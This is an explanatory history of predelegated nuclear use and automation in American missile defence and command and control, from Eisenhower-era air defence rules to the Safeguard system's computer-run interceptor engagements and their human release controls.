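# Pre-authorised missile defence and automation in nuclear command and control

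## How a missile attack is detected, decided on and answered

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile, with a range above 5,500 km, takes about half an hour to get from Russia to the United States. A government under such an attack can try to destroy the missile in flight with an interceptor, a missile built for that purpose, or it can fire its own missiles back. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Missile defence has a parallel system for controlling interceptors, which uses some of the same satellites and radars.

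Both chains have to work quickly, and people are slow. Governments have therefore authorised some firing in advance and let computers do much of the work, at least on the defensive side. Which decisions have they handed to officers or machines before any attack, and which have they kept for the head of government to make during one? How could either choice lead to a war, or a wider war, that nobody intended?

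### The three phases of flight

During the boost phase, the missile's engines are burning and their exhaust is bright. The missile is still fairly slow, and its warheads are still attached. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this phase at three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles.

The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The warhead, which is about a metre long, coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes alongside the spent rocket stage, debris and any decoys the attacker has added. The defender has plenty of time in this phase but may not know which object to shoot at, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in a near-vacuum.

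The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at a height of about 100 km. The physicists say it lasts less than a minute, while *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023), a Department of the Army field manual, gives 60 to 120 seconds. Either way, an interceptor for this phase has to be close to whatever it protects.

Total flight time depends mostly on distance. The Congressional Research Service gives around 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the American coast. The American Physical Society gives about 40 minutes for the roughly 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. In *Missile Defense*, a chapter in a Heritage Foundation survey of US military strength, Geller notes only that the defender has less time against short-range missiles, which fly up to 1,000 km. A rough estimate of their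 flight time treats the missile as a projectile launched from the ground at 45 degrees with no air resistance. It stays up for √(2 × range ÷ g) seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. That makes about four minutes for 300 km and seven and a half for 1,000 km.

### From first warning to launch order

Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, gives the most detailed public account of the American procedure in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, which sets it out minute by minute for a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

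Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. Cloud causes part of that delay. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that a missile takes 30 to 45 seconds to climb to 7 km, the height it must reach before a satellite can detect it through typical cloud cover. The satellites immediately send the data to warning centres, including those of the North American Aerospace Defense Command and of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. By minute four, the officers on duty there must report whether they have no, moderate or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

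Human judgement first enters at this step, attack assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present systems in which equipment detects and tracks possible launches semi-automatically and human operators interpret the data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the warning system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be mistaken for an attack.

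The second source, ground radar, comes late because it cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. In Blair's timeline, the radars confirm the attack only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already on the line. Between minutes four and nine, if the officers' confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect whatever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their likely death tolls, and to recommend a response.

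The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. Only the president has release authority, the right to order a weapon's use, and the Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The defence secretary and other senior people may be on the call, though Blair writes that they sometimes fail to join in time and only listen unless the president asks for their views.

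The president picks an option, normally from a book of prepared plans that an aide carries, and proves his or her identity with a code. Staff in a Pentagon war room turn the choice into a message about half the length of a tweet, containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons, and send it directly to the crews. Crews of the land-based missiles check the codes and fire over about five minutes, starting at minute 22. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines begin to fire around minute 35, and bombers based in the United States reach their launch points or targets eight to twelve hours after the attack began.

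### The time budget

All of this reduces to one subtraction, with every quantity counted from the enemy's launch:

time left to decide = latest useful moment to fire − time to detect, track and communicate

Communication takes time in both directions, up to the person who decides and back down to the weapon. In Blair's case, the first warheads arrive at minute 27 and the silos need five minutes to empty, so the launch must begin by minute 22. Detection, assessment, notification and briefing take ten minutes, and passing the order to the crews and checking it takes another five, which leaves seven minutes for the decision.

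Other estimates run from two minutes to twelve. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear risks, allows at most twelve and assumes that the launch process for land-based missiles takes only two. A 1975 report by the research institute RAND, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, whereas Blair allows ten minutes for the last one to leave its silo. Using RAND's figure in Blair's calculation would give the president ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best after establishing that an attack is real. Blair's seven minutes would also fall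 to two if the president waited for the radars until minute 15. Much of the disagreement may come from whether checking for a false alarm counts as part of the decision.

An attack with submarine-launched missiles would leave too little time to launch a response before the warheads land. If the warheads could hit the silos or command centres 15 minutes after launch, and it takes ten minutes to brief the president and ten more to launch missiles in response, those two steps alone would take five minutes longer than the time available.

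How long a government can wait before retaliating depends on which of its weapons would survive the attack. A silo cannot move, and the attacker knows where it is, so a government that wants to be sure of using the missile inside must launch it after sensors detect an attack and before the warheads land. This is launch on warning, which Lewis and many officials call launch under attack. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air don't impose this deadline, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a president could therefore delay the response. Delay is safe only if someone with the authority to give the order also survives, along with the means to send it.

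A defence cannot wait in this way. It must launch its interceptor no later than the time the target will reach the meeting point, minus the interceptor's flight time. For example, if a warhead will pass a given point at minute 25 and the interceptor needs ten minutes to reach it, the interceptor must leave by minute 15. If detection, tracking and communication have taken eight minutes, people have seven minutes to decide, and fewer if they want to watch the first shot and still have time for another. The Department of the Army calls the span between the earliest and latest possible launch the target engagement window. It differs for every interceptor and position, and is shorter against shorter-range missiles. Inside the atmosphere, where the American Sprint interceptor of the 1970s worked, the total time available is a matter of seconds.

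Time is also very short for interceptors meant to hit a missile in its boost phase. Stein and colleagues subtract the time needed to release the interceptor from the time the missile burns, and note that the fastest release they consider, 15 seconds, would leave "functionally no decision time". The defender would mainly lose the chance to catch a mistake. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" to mean the extra seconds in which a defender could find out whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other rocket or a deception, and whether the defence is working properly.

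Geller argues that a good missile defence gives leaders time, because a president who expects the interceptors to work need not retaliate at once. This seems right for an attack by one or two simple missiles, but it is hard to extend to a large Russian attack. The United States had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles when the physicists' panel revised its study in 2025, and the panel rated their capability as low even against North Korea. A leader would also have to trust the defence before seeing whether it had worked.

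### Delegation, advance rules and automation

When the subtraction gives too small a number, a government can save time in several ways, which public debate tends to run together.

A government can delegate the decision to fire to an officer closer to the weapon, who still assesses the situation and may decline to fire, but doesn't have to reach the president first. Or it can decide in advance by rule, for example to fire at any missile predicted to land inside a certain area. The government then makes the choice weeks or years ahead, and whoever is on duty only has to establish that the conditions hold. Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and against what a force may fire, contain many such rules. Pre-authorisation, also called predelegation, usually combines delegation with rules, since it gives a commander permission to use a weapon but only in stated circumstances.

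Automation, unlike delegation, means that a machine performs a step. If a computer calculates an interceptor's launch time after a president has personally approved the shot, the calculation is automated but the president has not delegated any authority. A lieutenant with delegated authority, meanwhile, can fire a gun by eye without a computer. People worry most about the combination, in which a machine by itself applies a rule set in advance, because nobody present when the weapon fires has judged whether the rule suits the case.

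The arrangements also fail in different ways. An officer with delegated authority can panic or misread orders. A rule can be wrong for a situation its author did not foresee, such as a civilian aircraft on a military flight path, and a machine can act on a faulty signal before anyone notices the fault.

Most real systems are partly automated, meaning that machines perform some steps between sensor and weapon and people perform at least one. The table compares the possibilities for missile defence with American practice for nuclear retaliation, as Blair and Agahi describe it.

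| Step | Missile defence | American nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | Machine | Machine |
| Track the missile and predict its impact | Machine | Machine |
| Judge whether it is an attack | Person or machine | Warning officers |
| Decide to fire | Person at the time, or machine under an advance rule | President |
| Choose weapons and targets | Person or machine; a computer works out the interceptor's course | President, from prepared plans |
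| Send the order | Person or machine | War-room staff, over electronic links |
| Fire | Person or machine | Crews, after checking the codes |
| Steer to the target | Machine | Machine |

A weapon system with a human "in the loop" fires only after a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" fires unless a person stops it. If the operator hesitates, faints or loses the connection, only the second system will fire.

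American policy on nuclear weapons is the stricter kind. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government promises to keep a person in the loop at every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the warning stage, where machines already do the detecting and tracking and people interpret the output.

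For defences, the choice between having an operator in the loop and on the loop is more open, but the time available limits how much control either arrangement gives. An operator in the loop who has ten seconds to approve a shot, based on a symbol on a screen, has little to go on beyond the system's own output, and may have less real control than an operator on the loop with ten minutes and a second sensor to consult.

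## Advance authority for nuclear air defence, 1955 to 1964

American presidents first gave officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons so that they could shoot down bombers. In the mid-1950s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile in service, and American planners feared a surprise raid by Soviet aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs. In August 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how technology could counter such threats. Forty-two outside experts took part, and the Killian panel finished its report in February 1955.

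The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence. It also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", when any use of a nuclear weapon needed the president's explicit permission. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents research by the historian Christopher Bright, the panel thought officers could hardly get permission in the time between detecting attacking bombers and having to fire at them.

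The need for advance authority is less obvious against bombers than against missiles. A 1957 headline in *U.S. News & World Report* gave two hours as the warning time the country was paying for, which would probably have been enough to reach the president once and get the weapons released for the whole battle. But the panel wanted to attack the bombers as soon as radar identified them, while they were still far from their targets, and every delay would bring them closer. A jet flying at 800 km an hour covers about 130 km in ten minutes. Washington also couldn't be counted on to answer quickly. The Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown that serious delays were possible in transferring weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military, even with officials at their desks and no bombs falling. This is only indirect evidence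 about permission to fire.

The National Security Council took up the panel's report on 4 August 1955. The Council accepted nuclear warheads as the main armament, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). It rejected a proposal to let the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missile batteries fire freely at planes above a certain altitude. Under that rule, a battery commander would have had little to judge except a plane's altitude. The Defense Department objected to the proposal, and the panel agreed with the department.

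Eisenhower signed the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" on 18 April 1956, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff later dated it 19 April. Two years later James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, wrote in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that officers could use nuclear weapons under specified conditions against an air attack on the United States, its territories and possessions. They could also do so in the coastal identification zones, where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. The government has kept a third item on Lay's list secret. Detailed rules for carrying out the authorisation followed on 7 December 1956, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

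### Genie and Nike-Hercules

Genie, the first of the new weapons, entered service on 1 January 1957. It was a rocket that a fighter fired at a bomber, and its warhead weighed 220 pounds (100 kg). The Army's Nike-Hercules, a larger missile launched from the ground, followed in 1958.

Both carried nuclear warheads because the anti-aircraft weapons of the time were inaccurate and their targets flew high and fast. A nuclear explosion destroys aircraft over a much larger volume than a conventional one, so the weapon can miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. Supporters also expected the explosion to destroy the bombs on board, which might otherwise fall on the country below.

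The Killian panel believed that people on the ground would be fairly safe. It calculated that all the air defence weapons together would have about the explosive power of one strategic bomb, and it dismissed the added radioactivity as "of no consequence at all". On 19 July 1957 a fighter fired a Genie that exploded 18,000 feet (5.5 km) above a photographer and five Air Force officers who had volunteered to stand there. The Air Force wanted both data and publicity for the weapon. One small explosion at that height could not show how a battle with many of them would affect people below.

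The government was more nervous about how neighbouring countries would react. In 1958 the Air Force and Army planned to fire Genie and Nike-Hercules over the Gulf of Mexico, 25 nautical miles from the nearest populated area. After consulting Cuba and Mexico, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged Eisenhower to move the tests to the Pacific, and the president stopped the Gulf tests a week before they were due. The episode suggests that other governments might not regard a nuclear explosion in the air as a minor event. It is not evidence that the fallout estimates were wrong, because the objections were diplomatic and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission also feared a bad public reaction.

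There was little protest at home. According to Time, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson announced that his department had begun to deploy nuclear weapons inside the United States for air defence. Bright found that, by 1961, air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

### What made an aircraft hostile

The scope of advance authority to destroy a hostile aircraft depends on how "hostile" is defined. The Continental Air Defense Command issued new rules on 13 May 1957, partly because of the new weapons. An official history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, describes the rules in detail.

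An aircraft was hostile if it presented a clear and present danger to the security of the United States and committed a hostile act. A commander could also declare an aircraft hostile if it lacked a proper flight clearance, presented the same kind of danger and met at least one of five further conditions:

- it carried the military markings of a known enemy, or of a country causing an air defence emergency;
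- it was in a coastal identification zone on a course that would take it over the continental United States;
- it failed to meet the identification standards after an air defence warning;
- the behaviour of incoming aircraft showed beyond reasonable doubt that an attack was under way, and it appeared to be part of the attack;
- intelligence indicated that attackers were on their way, and it appeared to be one of them.

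Any commander down to the head of an air division, which covered one region of the country, could make this declaration. Some of the conditions are loose. An off-course airliner might meet the second, and then only the officer's judgement of "clear and present danger" would protect it. Engagement normally began with signals, radio calls or warning bursts, and officers were to destroy the aircraft only if these failed.

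Missile batteries also had standing states of readiness. On "Weapons Tight", the normal state, they could fire only at aircraft that an officer had identified or declared hostile, or that were committing a hostile act. On "Weapons Free", they could fire at anything not identified as friendly. A controller could order "Hold Fire" to let friendly aircraft through, but the order lapsed automatically unless the division commander confirmed it at once. If communications in a sector failed completely, the local anti-aircraft commander chose the state himself, so a breakdown could give a junior officer more freedom to fire when he knew least about the rest of the battle.

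"Automatically" here refers to a rule about orders, not to a machine. Computers were beginning to combine radar tracks and direct fighters towards their targets, but officers decided whether an aircraft was hostile, and pilots and battery crews fired the weapons under authority Eisenhower had delegated.

Canada kept tighter control over its own airspace. Only the head of Canadian air defence or his deputy could order an attack, unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or a sector was under its highest warning. American batteries near the border needed a Canadian commander's agreement before firing over Canada. In June 1959 the two countries agreed that American fighters could carry nuclear weapons into Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared a raised state of readiness. An earlier agreement had required an air defence warning.

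Eisenhower meant the authorisation to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who led the Continental Air Defense Command, described it to *U.S. News & World Report* in September 1957. Asked whether he needed the president's permission to use an atomic rocket, he said that he did and that the president had already given it. He said his forces could use "any weapon at our disposal" if a hostile aircraft was in the system and did not have to contact Washington first, though they would probably "be on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

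Hardly anyone noticed the interview until *The New York Times* cited it in October 1958. The deputy defence secretary asked for an explanation and learned that the Pentagon had approved the article. Partridge had also disregarded a later instruction to stop discussing the subject, because he found its wording unclear. The confusion concerned only publicity, but the president trusted the same general to follow his written instructions on nuclear weapons.

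### The wider instructions of 1957 and 1959

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a second authorisation that went well beyond air defence. According to Lay, it also covered responses to attacks from the sea and to attacks by Soviet or Chinese bloc forces on American forces abroad or in international waters, as well as retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a February 1957 draft that ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons needed for the military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

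The authorisation had no effect until the Defense Department wrote instructions for commanders and the State Department and president approved them. This took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which the president said that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Dulles worried that the allies would find out and might then restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or expel American forces.

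Lay went through the next draft line by line and found several problems. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its major forces, yet it gave as an example a single submarine trying to enter a major port while submerged. It let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet or Chinese bloc, and Lay asked whether it might instead come from a Middle Eastern country. The draft also allowed nuclear weapons to be used against every part of the attacking forces, including those inside bloc territory. Lay noted that such a defence might amount to retaliation if it used long-range weapons.

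Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959. In their orders to the Atlantic commander, published by the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". If the commander lost contact with Washington, he had to try every available means of finding out whether an attack had taken place. He could assume that one had only after establishing that communication was impossible. Loss of contact therefore counted as evidence of an attack, although a technical failure could also cause it. The orders also required him to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. The government has released the orders only with large gaps, so the secret parts may contain further safeguards.

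Commanders overseas could use nuclear weapons without waiting for a nuclear attack. Burr notes that if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fit his view of deterrence. He thought Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction, and he trusted his commanders to stay within their orders.

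### Bundy's four emergencies

President John Kennedy left these arrangements in place, and President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version on 26 March 1964. That September, after his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, had talked publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled their use. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him privately that this was inaccurate and recommended admitting that instructions existed for certain very specialised emergencies, but Johnson did not correct the record.

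On 23 September, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, Bundy (1964) listed the four emergencies that the instructions covered. The word "space" in the first extends it to missile attack, against which the Army was developing a nuclear defence.

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Air or space nuclear attack on the United States | Military targets in the air or at sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
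| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

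Bundy traced the difference in the last column to Eisenhower, who believed that deciding to use nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit only military forces. Commanders could decide for themselves that contacting the president would take too long if the weapons were to be used in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, but they had to try to reach him before a strike that would do enormous damage to civilians and industry.

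Comparing the possible mistakes supports Eisenhower's distinction. An officer who wrongly fired a Genie at a stray aircraft would kill its crew and set off a nuclear explosion over his own country or its coast, but he would not give Soviet leaders a destroyed city to avenge. Mistaken retaliation would kill enormous numbers of people, and the Soviet Union would very probably fire back. Delay is also more dangerous in defence, since a bomber that gets through may destroy a city.

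The argument seems weaker at sea. An "imminent" attack has not happened yet, so a commander would have had to judge the intentions of a submarine that had fired nothing. If he was wrong, the United States would have used a nuclear weapon first, against a Soviet vessel in international waters, and Soviet leaders might have seen the loss of the submarine as the opening of a war. It is hard to call such a mistake much less serious, even if no civilian died.

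The reassurances about people on the ground also assumed explosions high in the air, but an attacker could choose to fly low. The drafters seem to have dealt with Lay's worry about defence turning into retaliation, since Bundy's first two cases cover only targets in the air or at sea, and the fourth explicitly excludes the Soviet Union.

The National Security Archive's analysis of the documents argues that presidents used advance authority partly to prevent an all-out war. They feared that a crisis over Berlin might begin with an attack on American forces, and they did not want the local commander's response to lead automatically to a strike on the Soviet Union. The restriction might have helped, but the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, from 1960, called for massive use of nuclear weapons in the initial attack. It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders would have cooperated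 in keeping a nuclear war limited, since they publicly rejected the idea.

### Florida in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis put the advance authority for nuclear air defence under pressure. The United States had planned for bombers from the north and now had to consider Soviet Il-28 bombers based in Cuba. It had no anti-aircraft missiles in or near Florida.

The military built a defence in Florida in a few days and deliberately armed it with conventional weapons. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official study written soon afterwards by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, counts 104 of the command's fighters in Florida on 22 October, the day Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles. All carried conventional arms. The same day, the command sent 161 fighters with full nuclear loads from 28 squadrons to 16 other bases around the country, so that an attack would not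 catch them together. It had never ordered such a flight before, and some of the receiving bases were not ready. According to the American Historical Association, the dispersal lasted until 17 November.

General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, ordered a mobile Nike-Hercules battalion to travel by train from Texas to the Miami area on 24 October. Two days later he questioned the rule that forces in Florida could use only high explosives. He told the Joint Chiefs that if Soviet bombers came from Cuba, it was "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability". He reminded them that he already had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances and asked whether the plan for Cuba had changed it. He also noted that in most places the Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads.

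The Joint Chiefs confirmed that the Florida forces were to be non-nuclear, but said Gerhart's forces could use nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to an attack. The next day, Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, an Army officer in the Joint Chiefs' war room, asked his staff whether the country's Nike-Hercules sites really had so few conventional warheads. They replied that this was mostly true, with two at each of 34 sites.

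Those 34 sites had 68 conventional missiles in total, fewer than the single battalion on its way to Florida, which had 72 missiles, all with conventional warheads. If Gerhart was right about most locations, the other sites had none. A battery with two conventional missiles could fire twice before its commander had to choose between using a nuclear weapon and letting the bombers pass.

The fighters had a similar problem. After about a week the command replaced one F-102A squadron in Florida because it wanted aircraft with unguided conventional rockets, which it thought worked better against low-flying bombers. McMullen and colleagues report that only one other F-102A squadron was suitable, because the command had already modified the rest to carry a nuclear missile as their main weapon.

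The episode can support either side of the argument about delegation. Gerhart asked before relying on his advance authority, and his superiors restricted it. The chain of command could therefore take back advance authority if it had time and working communications. But senior officers were trying to keep the defence against a raid from Cuba non-nuclear without knowing that years of purchases had left them few conventional weapons. If bombers had attacked somewhere else in the south-east, or if the "pattern of actions elsewhere" had looked threatening for an hour, the wish for a conventional defence might have had little effect.

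### How dangerous the arrangement was

Bright suggests that air defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the American nuclear arsenal. They were spread across the country, and officers could use them without a fresh decision by the president, so a crisis could have led to nuclear use that nobody intended. Wide deployment also brought ordinary accidents. In June 1960 a helium tank exploded at a New Jersey base for BOMARC, another nuclear air defence missile, and the fire engulfed one of the missiles. The unit had passed a nuclear safety inspection four days earlier. Spot checks outside the base found no radiation.

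Defenders of advance authority can point out that presidents allowed it only in an emergency, and that the commanders who held it could not treat every incursion as an attack. Crews kept Genie rockets and Nike-Hercules missiles ready for decades and never fired a nuclear-armed one at an enemy. That record is somewhat reassuring, but less than its length suggests, because very few days in that period were like those at the peak of the Cuban missile crisis in late October 1962.

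They can also argue that it deterred a surprise attack. A Soviet planner who knew that American officers could fire without asking would have had less reason to hope that a sudden raid, or the president's death, would paralyse the defence. This argument depends on the planner knowing about the authority. Because of Partridge's indiscretion, anyone who read American magazines could learn about the air defence authority. But the wider instructions were so secret that scholars first mentioned them in print in the early 1980s, and they probably deterred no one before then.

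Bright seems right about the risk of accidental or mistaken use, but "most dangerous" is harder to accept if danger means the risk of a general war. Washington and Moscow might have contained the crisis after a mistaken shot over Florida. The instructions for forces abroad carried a greater risk of escalation, because a commander who had lost contact with the president could have used nuclear weapons in Europe against a conventional attack.

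It is also unclear how much of this authority outlived the Cold War. When the first documents became public in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed. The White House declined to comment.

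## The Safeguard system: human release and computer-run engagement, 1963 to 1976

When President Johnson approved instructions in 1964 that covered nuclear attack through space, the Army had no system in service that could stop an intercontinental missile. It had begun developing one, Nike-X, the year before. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, was designing the computers, and Martin Marietta was designing a very fast interceptor. After two changes of name and purpose, Nike-X became Safeguard, the first American defence against intercontinental missiles to enter service.

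Safeguard was designed to be partly automated. Once people had decided to release the nuclear interceptors, computers assigned them to incoming warheads and timed the launches unless an officer stepped in.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

In 1967 the Johnson administration decided to deploy the Nike-X equipment as a system called Sentinel. The National Security Archive attributes the decision partly to the defence the Soviet Union had built around Moscow. Congressional hawks and the Joint Chiefs wanted an American response. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not want to speed up the arms race, so he justified Sentinel as a defence against China, which had no intercontinental missiles yet.

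*Chapter 3. SENTINEL System* describes a plan for 480 long-range and 192 short-range interceptors to protect the mainland and Alaska, with a separate battery for Hawaii. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, eight of the first ten areas the Army named for site surveys were near major cities.

President Richard Nixon changed the system's purpose in March 1969. Now called Safeguard, it would mainly defend the silos of America's land-based Minuteman missiles against a Soviet attack. It would also give the country some protection against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The Defense Department moved the planned sites away from the big cities and reduced their number to twelve.

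The new purpose made mistakes by the defence less serious. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told the National Security Council (1969) that the country did not have to save 90 per cent of its missiles, because a fraction of them was enough for deterrence. It could not accept a similar loss of its population. An officer guarding silos who held fire for too long might therefore lose a missile rather than a city.

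### Radars, interceptors and computers

Safeguard used two kinds of radar. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar faced north from a concrete building in North Dakota and steered its beam electronically. The Department of Defense's *Amendments to FY–70 Defense Budgets* (1969) gives its range as up to 2,000 miles (3,200 km). Within a minute or two of detecting an object, the radar could calculate where the object had come from and where it would land. The smaller Missile Site Radar had a range of several hundred nautical miles and four faces, which let it search the whole sky. It tracked incoming warheads and guided the interceptors.

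Spartan, the long-range interceptor, was 55 feet (17 m) long and carried a warhead of several megatons, meant to explode above the atmosphere, hundreds of miles from the launch site. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, testified that the warhead was nuclear because at such distances Spartan could not be sure of passing close enough to destroy its target with ordinary explosives (House Committee on Appropriations, *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971*, 1970). Estimates of how close a nuclear Spartan had to come varied. The Defense Department's paper allowed up to 30 miles, while Packard told the Council 20 miles and later lowered this to 12 for soft targets and four for hard ones.

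Sprint, the short-range interceptor, was a cone 27 feet (8 m) long with a warhead of about two kilotons. It was needed because an attacker could surround a warhead with decoys and scraps of metal. The atmosphere slows such light objects sooner than it slows a warhead, so the defence could delay launching Sprint until the warhead could be told apart from them, provided that Sprint then flew fast enough to intercept it.

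Computers linked the system's parts. *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD System*, in the history Bell Laboratories (1975) wrote for the Army, describes their scale. The missile site's computer had ten processors and carried out 10 million instructions a second at its peak. It had to send the radar new commands every few milliseconds. The programs that ran the battle contained 735,000 instructions, and the whole project required nearly 2.5 million.

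These programs searched for objects, tracked and classified them, and predicted the point of interception. They also assigned a missile, launched it, steered it and sent the command to detonate its warhead. The designers had little choice but to automate the later steps, because no human crew could have steered several interceptors by hand at these speeds.

*Chapter 9. SPRINT Missile Subsystem* describes the steps between the computer's launch order and the launch. Equipment in the underground cell activated the missile's battery, checked the wiring and hydraulics, and moved the steering vanes to test them. If a check failed, the equipment stopped the launch automatically. Otherwise, an explosive charge opened the cover, a piston threw the missile out, and the first stage ignited as it cleared the cell.

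The computer also kept sending each missile the time left until interception. If nearby nuclear explosions cut the radio link, a timer on board would set off the warhead at the predicted moment. Neither a person nor the ground computer could then stop the explosion.

### How many seconds a Sprint engagement left

The Defense Department said Sprint could travel 50 miles in about 50 seconds, an average of one mile (1.6 km) a second. It also said a site could protect an area up to 30 miles across if the attacker used decoys. At that average speed, a Sprint flying from the centre of the area to its edge would cover about 15 miles in about 15 seconds.

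A typical intercontinental warhead arrives at about 7 km per second, on a path about 23 degrees from the horizontal. If it keeps that speed, it loses 2.7 km of height every second. Suppose that Sprint is to meet it at a height of 15 km, about half the maximum for the interceptor. Then:

time for everything else = time until the warhead reaches 15 km − 15 seconds of Sprint flight

"Everything else" includes tracking, computing, preparing the missile and any human decision. The answer depends on when timing starts. The table assumes a range of 300 nautical miles for the site radar. The published testimony leaves out the height at which the radar can pick out the warhead from the decoys, so the table assumes 60 km.

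| Clock starts when | Position of the warhead | Time until interception | Time for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-range radar detects it | 3,200 km away | 454 seconds | More than 7 minutes |
| The site radar detects it | 560 km away | 74 seconds | About 1 minute |
| It enters the atmosphere | 100 km high | 31 seconds | 16 seconds |
| The radar can tell it from decoys | 60 km high | 16 seconds | 1 to 2 seconds |

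Bell Laboratories used the term "commit altitude" for the target's height when the interceptor had to launch. In this example it is about 56 km, only 4 km below the height at which the radar identifies the right object. If the sorting continued until the target had fallen to 50 km, Sprint could not make this interception and would have to defend a smaller area.

The result is sensitive to Sprint's speed. Sprint accelerated very hard, so its average speed over a short distance may have been higher than the published figure implies. If it covered the 15 miles in ten seconds, the time left in the last row would be between six and seven seconds. An officer could press a button in that time, but could do little to check the symbol on the screen first.

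The first row, at more than seven minutes, is very different. That is little time to reach a president, but it is enough for a person to consider whether an attack is under way. Spartan would use up more of that time than Sprint, because it had to be launched much earlier and fly much further.

### The human controls, from the president to the missile cell

According to *Chapter 12. Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, the commander of the Continental Air Defense Command needed presidential authority before his staff could make the interceptors available. Once the authority arrived, the staff, who worked in a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, entered it into the system as the Nuclear Employment Authority, using two controllers connected to a generator of coded messages.

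The Ballistic Missile Defense Center, the system's highest command post, was in the same mountain. Its computer received the coded message granting authority through a separate entry point, and the program that relayed the message to North Dakota ran only when one arrived there. This kept the authority apart from ordinary data. Equipment at the missile site decoded the message, showed the result on a wall display and separately informed the battle computer. *Chapter 11. Data Processing System* notes that the staff in Colorado could also use the same controllers to withdraw the authority.

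At this point the computer still could not fire the missiles. A coded switch in each missile cell interrupted one of the launch signals and the circuits that charged and triggered the missile's firing unit. A second coded message, the launch-enable message, had to close these switches before the computer's launch orders could reach the missiles. Another message would reopen them.

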